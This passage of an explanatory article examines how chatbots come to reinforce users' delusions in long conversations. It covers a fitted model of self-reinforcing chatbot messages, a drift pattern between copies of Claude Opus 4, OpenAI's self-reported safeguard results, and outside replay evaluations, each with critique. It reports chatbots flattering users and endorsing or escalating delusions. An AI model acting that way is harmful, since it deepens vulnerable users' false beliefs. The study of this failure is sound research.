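Here α is the baseline, and each $z$ is a running total of one party's earlier delusional messages. Each total is multiplied by $e^{-\lambda}$ at every turn. The β values set how strongly each total affects the next message. A second equation of the same form covers the user's messages.

The next table shows the effect of a single delusional message over successive turns, calculated from the paper's estimates of β and λ. The effect is measured in log-odds, and a turn is one message from the party being influenced.

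| Influence | At first | After 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.25 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's output, but the effect is almost gone three turns later. The chatbot's own earlier messages have a weaker effect that lasts long enough for the effects of several messages to add up. Averaged over the logs, this self-influence was the largest of the four influences, at 1.09. With no recent delusional messages, a chatbot message has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion. Adding 1.09 to the log-odds raises that chance to about 19%.

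This resembles the self-reinforcement in a verbatim loop, except that here the belief persists while the words change. If the pattern is causal, training a model to respond well to a user's first delusional message is not enough. The model also needs to train on conversations that already contain bad replies from the chatbot, so that it learns to change course. Similarly, fine-tuning on good reasoning alone barely reduced the loop rate of Liquid AI's model.

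Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of their model without any influence from chatbot to user, and it explained the logs significantly less well. They point out that this kind of evidence shows only that one message helps predict another, not that one causes the other. Two features of the study could make the influence look stronger than it is. The model allows for differences between participants but not between conversations, so a long conversation on a delusional subject would look like influence even if the subject alone kept it going. The program that labelled each message also read the three before it, so a delusional message could have affected the label of the next.

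Drift of this kind can occur without a human user to introduce a theme or keep returning to it. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies of the model with no set task. In 90 to 100% of them, the text soon turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity and other spiritual themes, and some ended in emoji or blank messages. The same shift happened within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations where the model had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Anthropic called the pattern an attractor and reported that it had not deliberately trained for it. The content was mostly harmless.

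### What OpenAI changed, by its own measurements

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards can fall short, and announces work to strengthen those safeguards. It also reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o.

OpenAI made a larger change on 3 October 2025 (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Working with more than 170 mental-health experts, it updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%.

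In May 2026 OpenAI described another measure, safety summaries, which are short notes on earlier signs of risk. The model can use them later, when a message would look harmless on its own. The summaries add information to the conversation, so their effect is separate from that of post-training. The table lists the results for both changes, all from OpenAI's own tests.

| Change | What OpenAI tested | Reported result |
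|---|---|---|
| October 2025 update | Following its rules on psychosis-related prompts | 27% before, 92% after |
| October 2025 update | Following its rules on suicide-related prompts | 77% before, 91% after |
| October 2025 update | Following its rules in longer conversations | 95% after |
| Safety summaries, May 2026 | Safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 50% improvement |
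| Safety summaries, May 2026 | Safe responses in long conversations about harming others | 16% improvement |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the first two results, and heise online's *ChatGPT* gives the third. The last two come from a summary by NeuronFeed, a news site.

The failure rate fell from 73% to 8% on psychosis-related prompts, a reduction of 89%, and from 23% to 9% on suicide-related prompts, a reduction of 61%. Neither reduction is within the 65 to 80% that OpenAI announced, so that range must come from other measurements. It means that 20 to 35% of the earlier failures remain, which could be a small share of all responses. heise online misreads it as meaning that more than 20% of all responses still fail.

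OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Choosing cases this way is useful for finding faults, but it exaggerates the improvement. Even an unchanged model would probably do better when retested on prompts it had failed, since some of the original failures were due to chance in sampling.

The 95% for longer conversations comes without an earlier figure for comparison, and its practical meaning depends on whether OpenAI counted whole conversations or single replies. If it counted conversations, one in twenty had a failure. If it counted replies, and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would be free of failures only 36% of the time.

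The gains from safety summaries are also hard to interpret, because an improvement of 50% could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. They cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they probably would not have helped a user like Brooks, whose delusion involved neither.

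OpenAI also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, because its tests had found that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. This may help once the system has recognised the distress, but it does less for a slow drift in which no single message looks urgent.

### What outside tests found

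Two independent studies compared older and newer models in multi-turn conversations. One of them, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, reports 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, a method that falls between testing single prompts and studying real users' logs. The researchers used both the API and the chat interface that ordinary users see, and two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 showed less flattery, less escalation and less reinforcement of delusions than ChatGPT-4o.

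This supports OpenAI's claim that its newer model is safer in this respect, but the sample is small, with only about 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface if the researchers divided them evenly. The results also differed greatly between the API and the chat interface. Most of the other tests, including the Center's 1,200 responses and the retest by Stamatis and colleagues, used the API, so their rates of harmful responses may be too high or too low for the product that people use.

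Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed parts of the real chat logs to newer models. They used 589 conversation histories from 18 participants, cut into windows of up to 20 messages. At each user turn, the tested model read the original conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. The researchers then discarded this reply and continued with the original text.

Every model showed less delusional, flattering and harmful behaviour than the original transcripts. This doesn't prove that newer models are safer, because GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, also did much better when the researchers reran it. They had selected histories that went badly, so a second attempt by the same model was likely to go better. The original chats may also have included instructions, saved memories or other context that the replay lacked. A newer model's gain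 is therefore its improvement over the GPT-4o rerun, which is smaller than its improvement over the transcripts.

Some harmful behaviours were rarer in larger and more recent models, but neither size, release date nor longer reasoning brought steady improvement across all categories. Almost every model still showed some of each behaviour.

The replay tests whether a model can recover from a conversation that has already gone wrong. It can't show whether the model would have let the conversation go wrong, because the user's messages are fixed and the model's replies don't affect what comes next. A model that gently challenged a false belief at the first turn might have changed the whole conversation, but in this test it gets the same transcript at the second turn as a model that agreed with everything.

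When GPT-5.4 received more of the earlier conversation, it produced more delusional content and discouraged violence less often. Length still had an effect after the researchers controlled for the chatbot's earlier replies. A developer who tests only the first few turns will therefore probably underestimate how often the model fails later, even in conversations of no more than 20 messages.
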